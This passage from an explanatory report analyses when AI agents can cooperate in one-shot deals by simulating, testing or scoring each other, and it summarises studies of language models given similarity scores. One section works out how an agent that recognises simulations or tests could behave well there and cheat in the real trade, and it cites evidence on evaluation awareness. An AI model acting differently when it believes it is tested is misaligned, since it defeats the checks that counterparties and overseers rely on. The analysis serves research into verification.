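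How much simulation can achieve depends on whether all the programs can use the same random numbers, for example from a public lottery. If they can, simulation can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Tennenholtz proved essentially the same result for programs that compare texts, but simulation doesn't require the texts to match.

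The result still holds without shared random numbers in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the furniture trade.

In other games it can fail. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, but if one defects, it takes 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a split that leaves everyone with 9, but a lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector.

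Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs can detect this in at most three quarters of its own runs, and they detect it independently. Both therefore hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation alone can't sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers.

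### When simulation costs money

Simulating a capable agent takes computing time, and often only one side will have access to the other's program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who could let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it is not, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines.

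Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always did so, the company would always be honest, and she would be wasting her money. But if she never did, the company would cheat. In equilibrium both sides choose at random:

- The company cheats 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of a simulation.
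- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Cheating then brings the company 1/6 of $150,000, or $25,000, exactly what honesty brings.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. At a price above $20,000, simulation would no longer be worth paying for. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects to be cheated and walks away without checking, also remains.

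Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. Outside such cases it can do harm:

- In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.
- The simulator can also lose. In one example it would normally get 2 and the other player 1. Once it can look ahead, the other player can commit to a tougher move, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way, and the payoffs become 1 and 2. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional.
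- Both can lose when the simulated player has a secret. Two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, but one of them will protect its share with a password. If the other can simulate its choice of password, it won't enter the business at all.

The last case matters for purchasing agents, because running a copy of an agent to check whether it is honest may also reveal the highest price it would pay.

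Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator does whatever is best for itself once it knows the other's move. That leads Alice to trust an honest AI, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma like the furniture trade, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. If the Lisbon agent learned that the Hanoi agent would do its work, it could invent its own report and collect 3. Simulation therefore helps here only if the simulator has bound itself to copy the move it sees and the other side knows this.

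If Lisbon can make that commitment, it doesn't need to simulate every time. It could simulate with probability 0.4 and otherwise cooperate at once, which creates a gap of 0.4. At $500 per simulation, this would cost $200 per deal on average and leave Lisbon with a gain of $1,800.

### Agents that choose at random

Alice's simulation showed exactly what the AI would do. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a copy may choose differently from the original. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues examine a simulator that can learn only how often the other agent cooperates.

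In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She gains $20,000 if it is honest and loses the whole loan if it is not. Bob doesn't need a robot that is always honest, because Alice will still lend if her simulation shows that it cheats slightly less than one time in six. Her expected profit is then almost zero, which is too little to cover the cost of the simulation. Because she expects this, she doesn't simulate the robot, and the two are in the same position as if she couldn't.

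Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer option, such as a loan that earns her $10,000 if the robot is honest and loses her $25,000 if it cheats. She would then choose the safer loan if the robot were honest less than 88% of the time. Because that loan also earns Bob less, he has a reason to keep the robot honest more often than that, and both sides can profit if simulation is cheap.

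Running several simulations can also deter occasional cheating. In a game from Cooper and colleagues, one player can keep 3 or send it to another, who receives 6 and can either return 4 or keep it all. Suppose the sender simulates the recipient once and sends the money only if the simulated recipient returns 4. A recipient that always returns 4 gets 2, but one that keeps everything a quarter of the time averages 2.25. If the sender instead requires two independent simulations to return 4, the recipient that sometimes keeps everything averages only 1.69.

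### When simulations make mistakes

Suppose a simulation predicts the Lisbon agent's move correctly with probability *a*, whether it cooperates or defects, and the Hanoi agent copies the prediction. The dependence gap is then 2*a* − 1, so, as with reading code, the accuracy must exceed 2/3 for Lisbon to do better by cooperating. At 60% accuracy, Lisbon averages 0.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. At 70%, it averages 1.1 from cooperating and 0.9 from defecting.

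A high overall accuracy isn't enough if most of the errors favour defectors. Suppose a simulator recognises 95% of cooperators but mistakes 70% of defectors for cooperators. In a market where nine agents in ten cooperate, it is right 88.5% of the time. But the gap between those two rates is only 0.25, and each agent would do better to defect.

Errors also build up when two programs simulate each other. If each simulation in a chain gives the wrong answer one time in ten, two of Oesterheld's programs with ε at 0.1 cooperate only 68% of the time, because a mistake deep in the chain passes up through it. Raising ε to 0.5 shortens the chains and increases cooperation to 92%. But at this error rate, ε must stay below about 0.58, or the other side would do better to defect.

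### How well language models predict models

Asking a model what it would do takes much less computation than simulating it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well this works with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The paper compared ways of predicting which situations would bring out more of each behaviour. A correlation of 0 means the predictions did not track the behaviour at all, and 1 means they tracked it perfectly.

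| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Running the model in similar, invented situations | 0.14 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
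| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

These correlations can't be compared directly with the two-thirds threshold, which applies to single choices. As a very rough guide, if predicted and actual rates both followed bell curves, predictions with a correlation of 0.5 would fall on the correct side of the median two times in three. Only the last row reaches 0.5.

The last row wouldn't support cooperation anyway, because a forecast based on how other models behave stays the same if the Lisbon furniture maker secretly instructs its own agent to defect. The forecast therefore gives the company no reason to cooperate, however accurate it is on average. A dependence gap requires a prediction that responds to the particular agent, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign that models' accounts of themselves draw on special self-knowledge. These accounts were also flattering. When a high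 rate of some behaviour was harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

Training may make models slightly better at predicting themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers attribute such results to similarity, since models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. Similarity would still help two agents built on the same model predict each other. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict.

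Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models do much better with short programs. But none of these studies measured how often one language model correctly predicts another's choice in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the figure the two furniture makers would need.

### What the simulator has to copy

Simulation avoids the weaknesses of self-description only if the copy and its situation are accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that running the model itself in similar situations poorly predicted how it behaved in the real tests. The predictions were no better when the model that invented the situations had seen the real questions.

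To simulate the Lisbon agent, the Hanoi agent would need:

- **The same model.** This may be the easiest part, because anyone can pay to use the models behind most agents. The versions and settings must match too.
- **The same instructions and memory.** These are private, and the Lisbon furniture maker could hand over a false set or change the real one afterwards.
- **The same situation.** The copy must receive the messages, search results and supplier's replies that the real agent would receive, perhaps over several days of work.

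Even a perfect copy may be of little use for predicting an agent that chooses at random. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of Affonso's games, and two independent runs of an agent with that rate would match only 51% of the time. Running the copy many times would show how often the agent cooperates, but not what it will do this time.

### Agents that can tell a simulation from the real event

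Suppose the Lisbon agent can always tell whether an encounter is real. It could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real trade. The Hanoi agent could not tell this agent from an honest one, so it would cooperate with both. The dependence gap would be zero, and Lisbon would collect 3. This is an undetectable deviation, a change of program that does not alter anything the other side can see.

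An agent can gain by cheating even if it can't always tell a simulation from a real encounter. Suppose a clue appears in a fraction *r* of real encounters and a fraction *s* of simulations, and the Lisbon agent defects only when it sees the clue. In the real trade, it skips the work with probability *r*, which saves it 1. In the simulation, it is caught with probability *s* and loses a report worth 3. Cheating therefore has a higher average payoff than honesty when *r* is more than three times *s*. An agent that correctly identifies 90% of simulations and 90% of real encounters would average 2.6 by cheating this way, against 2 for honesty. Cheating would be better at any accuracy above 75%.

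This problem doesn't arise in Oesterheld's model, because a simulated program receives exactly the same input as a real one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that watch simulations of their own encounter before acting, and it also assumes that they can't tell whether they are being simulated. It considers two objections to this assumption. One is that a conscious agent might know that it is not a simulation, and the other, more practical, is that a capable agent could run a randomly chosen experiment that the simulator hasn't prepared for. For example, the Lisbon agent might look up an obscure fact about the supplier's town and see whether a sensible answer comes back.

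Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, or 95% when the transcripts showed agents carrying out tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even this model did worse than a simple human baseline. A careful simulation of a routine purchase might also be harder to spot. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. Tests of dangerous behaviour often involve tasks so unusual that a model has reason to be suspicious, but buying from a supplier is ordinary business, so the Hanoi agent's main problem would be building a convincing environment.

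An agent simulating another couldn't rely on the copy to mention any suspicion that it was in a simulation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished tests from real use, yet more than 93.9% of their responses showed no sign of this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that a model's silence about being tested doesn't show that it hasn't noticed.

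The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how far they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. Nobody had instructed these models to cheat, but a furniture maker that stands to gain $1,000 could tell its agent to look for signs of a simulation.

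The simulator can run more simulations and cooperate only if the copy cooperates in all of them. Suppose a clue appears in 30% of real encounters and 5% of simulations. An agent that defects when it sees the clue gains 0.15 on average against a simulator that runs one simulation. If the simulator runs ten independent simulations, the copy defects in at least one of them 40% of the time, and the agent loses 0.9 on average.

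Running more simulations doesn't help the Hanoi agent if the clue never appears in them. The Lisbon agent might wait for an escrow service to sign a fresh random number, which the service does only for real deals. The signature protects the Lisbon agent from impostors, but it also lets the agent know that the trade is real. The Hanoi agent can't forge the signature for the copy. It could change the copy to accept a false one, but then it would no longer be simulating quite the same program.

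## How much must be visible before a check is a check

The Hanoi agent may never be able to read or run the Lisbon agent's program, because the furniture maker and the model's developer both have secrets to protect. But the two owners might let a neutral company examine both agents and give each side a single number for how differently the agents decide. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out when such a number is enough to make cooperation stable in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023).

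### Cooperating with agents that are similar enough

In the model, each owner submits a policy that determines how its agent acts for every reported difference between the two agents' policies. Under the simplest useful policy, the agent cooperates if the reported difference is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. The true difference between two such policies is the distance between their thresholds. Each agent sees this distance plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

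Suppose both owners set the threshold at 1. The true difference is then 0, the reported difference never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Now suppose the Lisbon furniture maker lowers its threshold to 0.9. Both agents see differences that are 0.1 larger, so the Hanoi agent defects whenever its error exceeds 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. The Lisbon agent also has a stricter threshold, so it defects whenever its error exceeds 0.8, which happens 20% of the time.

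The table shows what happens as Lisbon lowers its threshold further while Hanoi's stays at 1.

| Lisbon's threshold | Lisbon agent cooperates | Hanoi agent cooperates | Lisbon's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If Lisbon lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*, its agent defects with probability 2*d* and the Hanoi agent defects with probability *d*. The Hanoi agent therefore defects half as often as Lisbon's, which is a dependence gap of 1/2. The furniture trade requires only 1/3, so Lisbon's payoff falls from 2 to 2 − *d*. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, because the Lisbon agent already cooperates every time and a greater distance between the policies would only make the Hanoi agent defect more. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium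 for both sides to set a threshold of 1.

An owner that wants its agent to defect every time does better with a threshold of 0.5 than with 0, because 0.5 makes the agent's policy look more like Hanoi's. A check that catches nearly all ordinary defectors therefore does little to deter defection if an owner can submit one disguised well enough to pass.

The gap of 1/2 is enough whenever cooperation is worth at least twice as much to the receiver as it costs the giver. If an honest report were worth only $1,500, the required gap would be 2/3, and each owner would gain by lowering its threshold.

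The shape of the error distribution matters more than the size of the errors. If errors ranged from 0 to 10, the owners could set their thresholds at 10 and have the same incentives as before. But if errors can be arbitrarily large, full cooperation is impossible, because only an agent that ignored the number could cooperate every time, and the other side would exploit it. When errors follow a bell curve and the benefit is exactly twice the cost, the two sides can cooperate at most half the time. With the furniture trade's payoffs, that limit rises to about 95%.

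The number doesn't guarantee cooperation. With errors between 0 and 1, any two equal thresholds in that range form an equilibrium. If both thresholds are 0.6, for example, each side cooperates 60% of the time and earns 1.2. If both owners choose thresholds of 0 or less, both agents always defect, and neither owner can do better by changing only their own threshold.

### One bit can be enough

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a signal with only two values, such as "same" and "different", can support essentially every outcome that full access to each other's programs can. The owners first agree on a policy for each side. The signal is "same" if both owners submit the agreed policies and "different" otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the agreement when it receives "same" and punishes the other side when it receives "different", which in the furniture trade means defecting.

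This works like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, except that an outsider makes the comparison. This improves privacy, since neither furniture maker sees the other's instructions. But both must trust the outsider to compare the policies that will actually run and to report the result truthfully. As Kundu and colleagues point out, the model assumes a credible signal but does not explain how anyone would produce it.

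The two-valued signal can also support the kind of lopsided agreement that is possible between agents that read each other's programs. But that requires a strange measure of similarity, which gives "same" for two different policies and "different" for two copies of one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural measures lead to equal treatment. Their result covers symmetric games in which, as in the furniture trade, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions. It requires three things of the measure:

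- It treats both sides alike.
- It tends to be lowest for exact copies.
- A high value reveals nothing specific about the other policy.

Under these conditions, both sides get the same payoff in the best equilibrium. If one side earned less, its owner could do better by submitting a copy of the other side's policy.

When a measure lacks the third property, a player can use it to make threats. In one of the paper's examples, a policy takes a greedy action against partners that give way, but chooses a move that hurts both players badly if the partner's policy includes the same greedy action, so the partner does best to give way.

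### Learning to respond to the number

Owners rarely write an agent's policy by hand, so it matters whether agents can learn to use such a signal. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. A network cooperated by producing outputs close to those of one mathematical function and defected by producing outputs close to those of another. Each network also saw a noisy measure of how far its outputs were from its partner's. Each network received a payoff of −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection.

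The networks took turns learning, each adjusting to maximize its payoff against the other's current version. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

The researchers then prepared other networks by training each one to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. After this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. To check that these outcomes were stable, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved a network's payoff.

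Preparation matters because a network gains by responding to the signal only if its partner already does. Otherwise, defecting is always better, so neither network gains by starting to respond. Even the prepared networks became somewhat less cooperative once they began learning against each other. A training method in which each learner accounts for how its partner will learn sometimes produced cooperation without preparation, but the same settings often failed when the researchers changed the random starting point.

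*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) calculates how strongly agents must respond to each other before learning leads toward cooperation. In its model, each agent has one adjustable number. An agent's chance of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times its partner's, so γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other. Near the point where both agents cooperate half the time, a small change that makes the Lisbon agent 1% more likely to cooperate makes the Hanoi agent γ% more likely to. The dependence gap is therefore γ. For the furniture trade, the paper's formula gives a critical value of exactly 1/3. Learning starts to move both agents toward defection if γ is below this value and toward cooperation if it is above.

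Todorov and colleagues then let neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started with a response of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response did so unreliably. Each side can see all of the other's parameters, so the difficulty isn't due to a noisy signal. Both experiments suggest that developers who want agents to cooperate with similar partners should build in the response, because ordinary training may never find it.

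### Replacing an agent without anyone noticing

A similarity score is one kind of partial information. An agent may also know which company developed its partner's model, or how the partner answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues describe all such cases with one model of *partial transparency*. Each program receives a set of probabilities for the programs it might be facing, and these probabilities depend on which program the other owner submitted. If they always give that program a probability of 1, the agents are in effect reading each other's code. If they are the same whatever the other owner submits, the agents know nothing about each other, and the owners are playing the original game.

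Between these extremes, the key factor is whether an owner can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. In this model, a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every signal it might receive and every action, it could submit a second program that the other side can't distinguish from the first and that takes that action in response to that signal.

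Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players don't choose at random.) Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but the Lisbon agent could get more by changing its move while the Hanoi agent's move stayed the same. The Lisbon furniture maker could then submit a look-alike program that makes the better move, and the Hanoi agent would receive the same signal and act as before. The original programs would therefore not be in equilibrium after all, so each agent must already be making its best reply to the other's move, as in a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

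Mutual defection is the Prisoner's Dilemma's only Nash equilibrium, so the theorem leaves it as the only outcome. This holds however much else the agents know about each other. The Hanoi agent might know the Lisbon agent's developer, its software and the full text of its last thousand reports. But if the Lisbon furniture maker could change one private instruction without changing any of that, none of it can sustain cooperation in a single trade.

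Two common sources of information have this weakness:

- **A shared model.** Both agents may run on the same language model, but either owner can tell its own agent to defect and keep the model.
- **Tests.** As with simulations, Duclaux and colleagues note, testing deters defection only if an agent can't tell real inputs from test inputs.

The two-valued signal described above avoids the problem because only the agreed policy produces "same", so no defector can be mistaken for it. More generally, deviations can be undetectable only if every signal is produced by at least two programs, one that cooperates and one that defects. A signal that is different for every program therefore rules out undetectable deviations, but it doesn't ensure cooperation, because the programs still have to use it well.

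### A sharp threshold in a small experiment

Duclaux and colleagues also ran their experiment under partial transparency, with eight short programs, to see how much information was enough. One program always cooperates, one always defects, and two others are FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will, and its near-opposite, CUPOD. The other four first simulate their partner against simple opponents. One, for example, does whatever its partner would do to a program that always cooperates.

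The researchers adapted each program to uncertain information by adding a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its partner is one it would cooperate with. If it is 70% sure that it faces one such partner and 15% sure that it faces another, the total is 85%, so it cooperates at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

They also measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs, and a transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much as a choice among six.

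The experiment used two kinds of signal. A program is hard to distinguish from programs that act like it when the signals are behavioural, and from programs written like it when they are code-based. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium, to the nearest hundredth tested.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
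| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and it remained one at every higher level. Completely cautious programs needed complete transparency to cooperate.

Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulations of competing populations. Every population ended in full cooperation at or above the threshold, and nearly all ended in mutual defection below it. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of transparency with behavioural signals, where the populations kept cycling among four programs and reached mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

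The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain these thresholds, because at every transparency above zero, no two of the eight programs produced the same set of probabilities. A program that knew how the researchers had generated the signals could have worked out exactly which partner it faced. But the programs only added up probabilities and cooperated if the total reached the level set by their caution. That total rises gradually with transparency, so a program defects until transparency is high enough for the total to reach that level. How much an agent needs to see therefore depends on how well it interprets what it sees.

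### How far eight programs can be a guide

We can learn little about real agents from the exact thresholds. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys, and the figure of *0.48* is specific to these eight programs, these signals and this rule of caution. They tried larger and smaller sets of programs only at full transparency. Their results also assume one answer to the unsolved question of how long certain proofs must be. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, with ranges in between where full cooperation is impossible.

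A more serious limitation is that nobody could add a new program designed to exploit the signals. Suppose an owner writes a ninth program that acts exactly like FairBot when it is certain who its partner is and defects otherwise. The behavioural signal compares how programs act against known partners, so it would be the same for this program as for FairBot. At any transparency below 1, the ninth program would be uncertain and would defect, scoring 3 whenever a FairBot partner had good enough information to cooperate.

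Real owners can write such programs, or add a sentence to an agent's instructions. The experiment still shows that cooperation can be stable without complete transparency, at least when owners must choose from a known list. The theorem is a better guide for agents that their owners can freely modify, because it concerns whether a defector could look the same as a cooperator.

### Signals that respond to defection

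Suppose the Hanoi agent learns that it and the Lisbon agent have a similarity score of 95%. The number could have come about in two ways:

- The neutral company takes the two final programs, instructions included, compares how they would act in this trade and then locks them so that nobody can change them.
- A testing firm gave both agents the same thousand questions last year, and they agreed on 950.

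If the Lisbon furniture maker switched to an agent that defects, the first score would probably fall, but the second would still be 95%. Only the first score is verification, because only it depends on whether the agent is a defector, and you can't tell this from the numbers alone.

A noisy check is still verification if a defector is less likely than a cooperator to pass it. Here are some signals the Hanoi agent might receive, and whether each would change if the Lisbon furniture maker secretly told its agent to defect.

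| Signal | Would it change? |
|---|---|
| An exact comparison of the complete programs that will run | Yes |
| A noisy measure of how differently the programs act in this trade | On average |
| Results of tests that the agent can't distinguish from a real trade | Probably, with enough tests |
| Results of tests that the agent can recognise | Not if the agent behaves well only in tests |
| The name of the underlying language model | No |
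| A similarity score from last year's tests | No |

Oesterheld and colleagues give a simple example of a signal that doesn't depend on an agent's policy. Each owner picks a number from 1 to 100 as a tag for its agent, and the agents see each other's tags before they choose whether to cooperate. A policy might cooperate only with agents that have the same tag, but a defector can use that tag too, so both agents defect in every Nash equilibrium. The same is true of any signal that stays the same when the policy changes.

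In simulations of evolving populations, tags have nevertheless kept some cooperation going. Agents with a certain tag happen to cooperate more with each other, so they do well and multiply. Eventually a defector with the same tag appears and takes over the group, but by then another cooperative tag may have emerged. This can maintain average cooperation in a large population, but it gives two furniture makers that meet once no reason to keep their agreement.

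Timing also matters. If an agent can still change its mind after the neutral company has measured it, its real choice can't affect the score. A score that changes only after a defection also comes too late. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a repeated game in which the only information is whether the two players have made the same move in every round so far. That is enough for grim trigger, but grim trigger's threat works only if there are further rounds.

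A responsive signal can still be too weak. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) developed a way to calculate how strong it must be, to explain why people often cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that a person who intends to cooperate believes a change of plan might show, for example in a guilty expression. Suppose the Lisbon agent expects the Hanoi agent to cooperate with probability β, but thinks that if it decided to defect, Hanoi would notice with probability α and defect in return. Lisbon therefore expects Hanoi to cooperate with probability β if Lisbon cooperates and (1 − α)β if Lisbon defects, a gap of αβ. In the furniture trade, Capraro and Halpern's condition for cooperating is that αβ exceeds 1/3. If β is 0.9, the chance of being noticed must be above 37%.

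This calculation uses only what the Lisbon agent believes. Capraro and Halpern cite evidence that people overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, which may lead them to cooperate even when nobody could tell if they didn't. An owner that can test its agent's disguises has less reason to make that mistake.

Forgery also weakens a signal. In the threshold example, suppose an owner submits the best-disguised defector and can forge a perfect score for it with probability *m*. The Hanoi agent then cooperates with the defector with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 instead of 1/2. The gap shrinks to (1 − *m*)/2, so honesty remains the better choice only if forgeries succeed less than a third of the time.

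A weak check can be enough when more is at stake or when something else supports it. If an honest report were worth $10,000 and still cost $1,000, a gap just over 0.1 would be enough. In the original trade, a gap of 0.1 would be enough if defectors also reliably lost a deposit of more than $700. A signal that doesn't respond at all adds nothing in either case, however high the score.

When a signal responds to an agent's policy, the owner's choice of policy affects the score, and the score affects what the other agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse the game from the owners' position, which avoids the dispute over theories of choice.

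A fixed score offers no such causal reason to cooperate, because an owner can switch to a defector, or an agent can defect, without changing the score. The only reason left is the correlation between the two agents' choices. To test whether language models act on this correlation, Kundu and colleagues gave them a score that stayed the same whatever they chose.

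## Similarity scores given to language models

In their experiment, Kundu and colleagues told a language model that its partner's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to its own. The model then chose once whether to cooperate. At first, the researchers picked the percentage without measuring similarity.

### The prompt and the payoffs

The nine models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and the older GPT-4o. Each received the rules of a one-shot game, with neutral names for the actions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt then gave the percentage as a measure of how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The models were also told that each agent was independently pursuing its own points and that the partner had the same information.

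The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the researchers collected ten answers from each model at each step. One control prompt left out similarity, and another included a statement that a score existed but was unavailable.

The first version of the prompt told a model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. In some answers, this was taken to mean a vague resemblance in style or values. In others, it was taken to mean the chance that the two choices would be correlated, or the chance that both agents drew their answers from the same distribution. Because these readings call for different decisions, the researchers kept revising the prompt until most answers were based on similarity in decision-making.

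In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, as in the furniture trade, but a partner's cooperation raises it by 2 instead of 3, so the dependence gap must exceed 1/2 instead of 1/3. If a model treats the score as the chance that its partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise, the break-even score is 50%.

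### How the nine models responded

Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Each reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok became more cooperative over several steps.

GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random throughout and became more cooperative only slowly as the score rose.

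Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further. With ten answers per score, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too small to explain that fall. The model's written reasoning offers a better explanation. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating would bring 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. At 100%, it argued that both agents would recognise defection as the dominant action and therefore defect. It used the similarity to predict its partner's choice, but only after it had chosen to defect because defection was dominant.

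Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a score existed. They apparently treated the comparison of the two agents as a reason to cooperate, even without knowing the result.

### What happens in the other 20%

A score of 80% does not specify what the partner does in the other 20% of cases. Most answers were based on the assumption that the partner would then make its own rational choice, which in this game is to defect. A few were based on the assumption that it would do the opposite of what the model did. The choice of assumption has a large effect, as the table shows for a score *s*.

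| If the partner doesn't follow the model's choice, it... | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Cooperating pays if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 2*s* | 1 | 50% |
| does the opposite | 2*s* | 3 − 2*s* | 75% |

Claude Haiku's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 come from the "opposite" assumption. If other models sometimes made the same assumption, that would help explain why they reached full cooperation only at scores of 60% to 80%, although the break-even score under the more common assumption is 50%.

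The dependence gap is *s* under the first assumption and 2*s* − 1 under the second. A score of 60% could mean a gap of 0.6, which is enough for cooperation here, or 0.2, which isn't. Two agents that receive the same score but make different assumptions can reach opposite decisions, even if both calculate correctly.

Even a single model did not always reason the same way. At a score of 60%, Gemma calculated in one answer that cooperating had the higher expected payoff, but in another it defected because defection is dominant. At 50%, Kimi calculated equal expected payoffs in two answers, then cooperated in one and defected in the other because defecting would be safer if the score were slightly wrong.

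To analyse the reasoning on a larger scale, Kundu and colleagues had another model check each answer for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was prominent at every score, and concern for the two players' combined payoff was mostly absent. *Superrationality* became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. This is the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, so each should take this into account. The models seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain from it, not out of goodwill towards agents like themselves.

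### An equilibrium for agents that expect to change together

Kundu and colleagues formalized this kind of reasoning as a *similarity equilibrium*, in which a player considering a change of strategy assumes that each of the other players will make the same change with some probability *b* and otherwise stay put. In a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that everyone else will stay put.

Suppose two players both use strategy *s*, and write *u*(*x*, *y*) for a player's expected payoff from using *x* against *y*. Their shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *t*,

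*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ (1 − *b*) *u*(*t*, *s*) + *b* *u*(*t*, *t*).

When *b* is 0, the last term disappears and the condition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When *b* is 1, the players are in effect exact copies. Each compares only outcomes in which both act alike, so they must choose the best of those.

In the furniture trade, each side gets 2 when both cooperate. An agent that switches to defection gets 0 if its partner also switches, which has probability *b*, and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3(1 − *b*). Cooperation is therefore stable when *b* is at least 1/3. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation gets 2 if its partner also switches and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3*b* − 1, so defection is stable only when *b* is at most 1/3.

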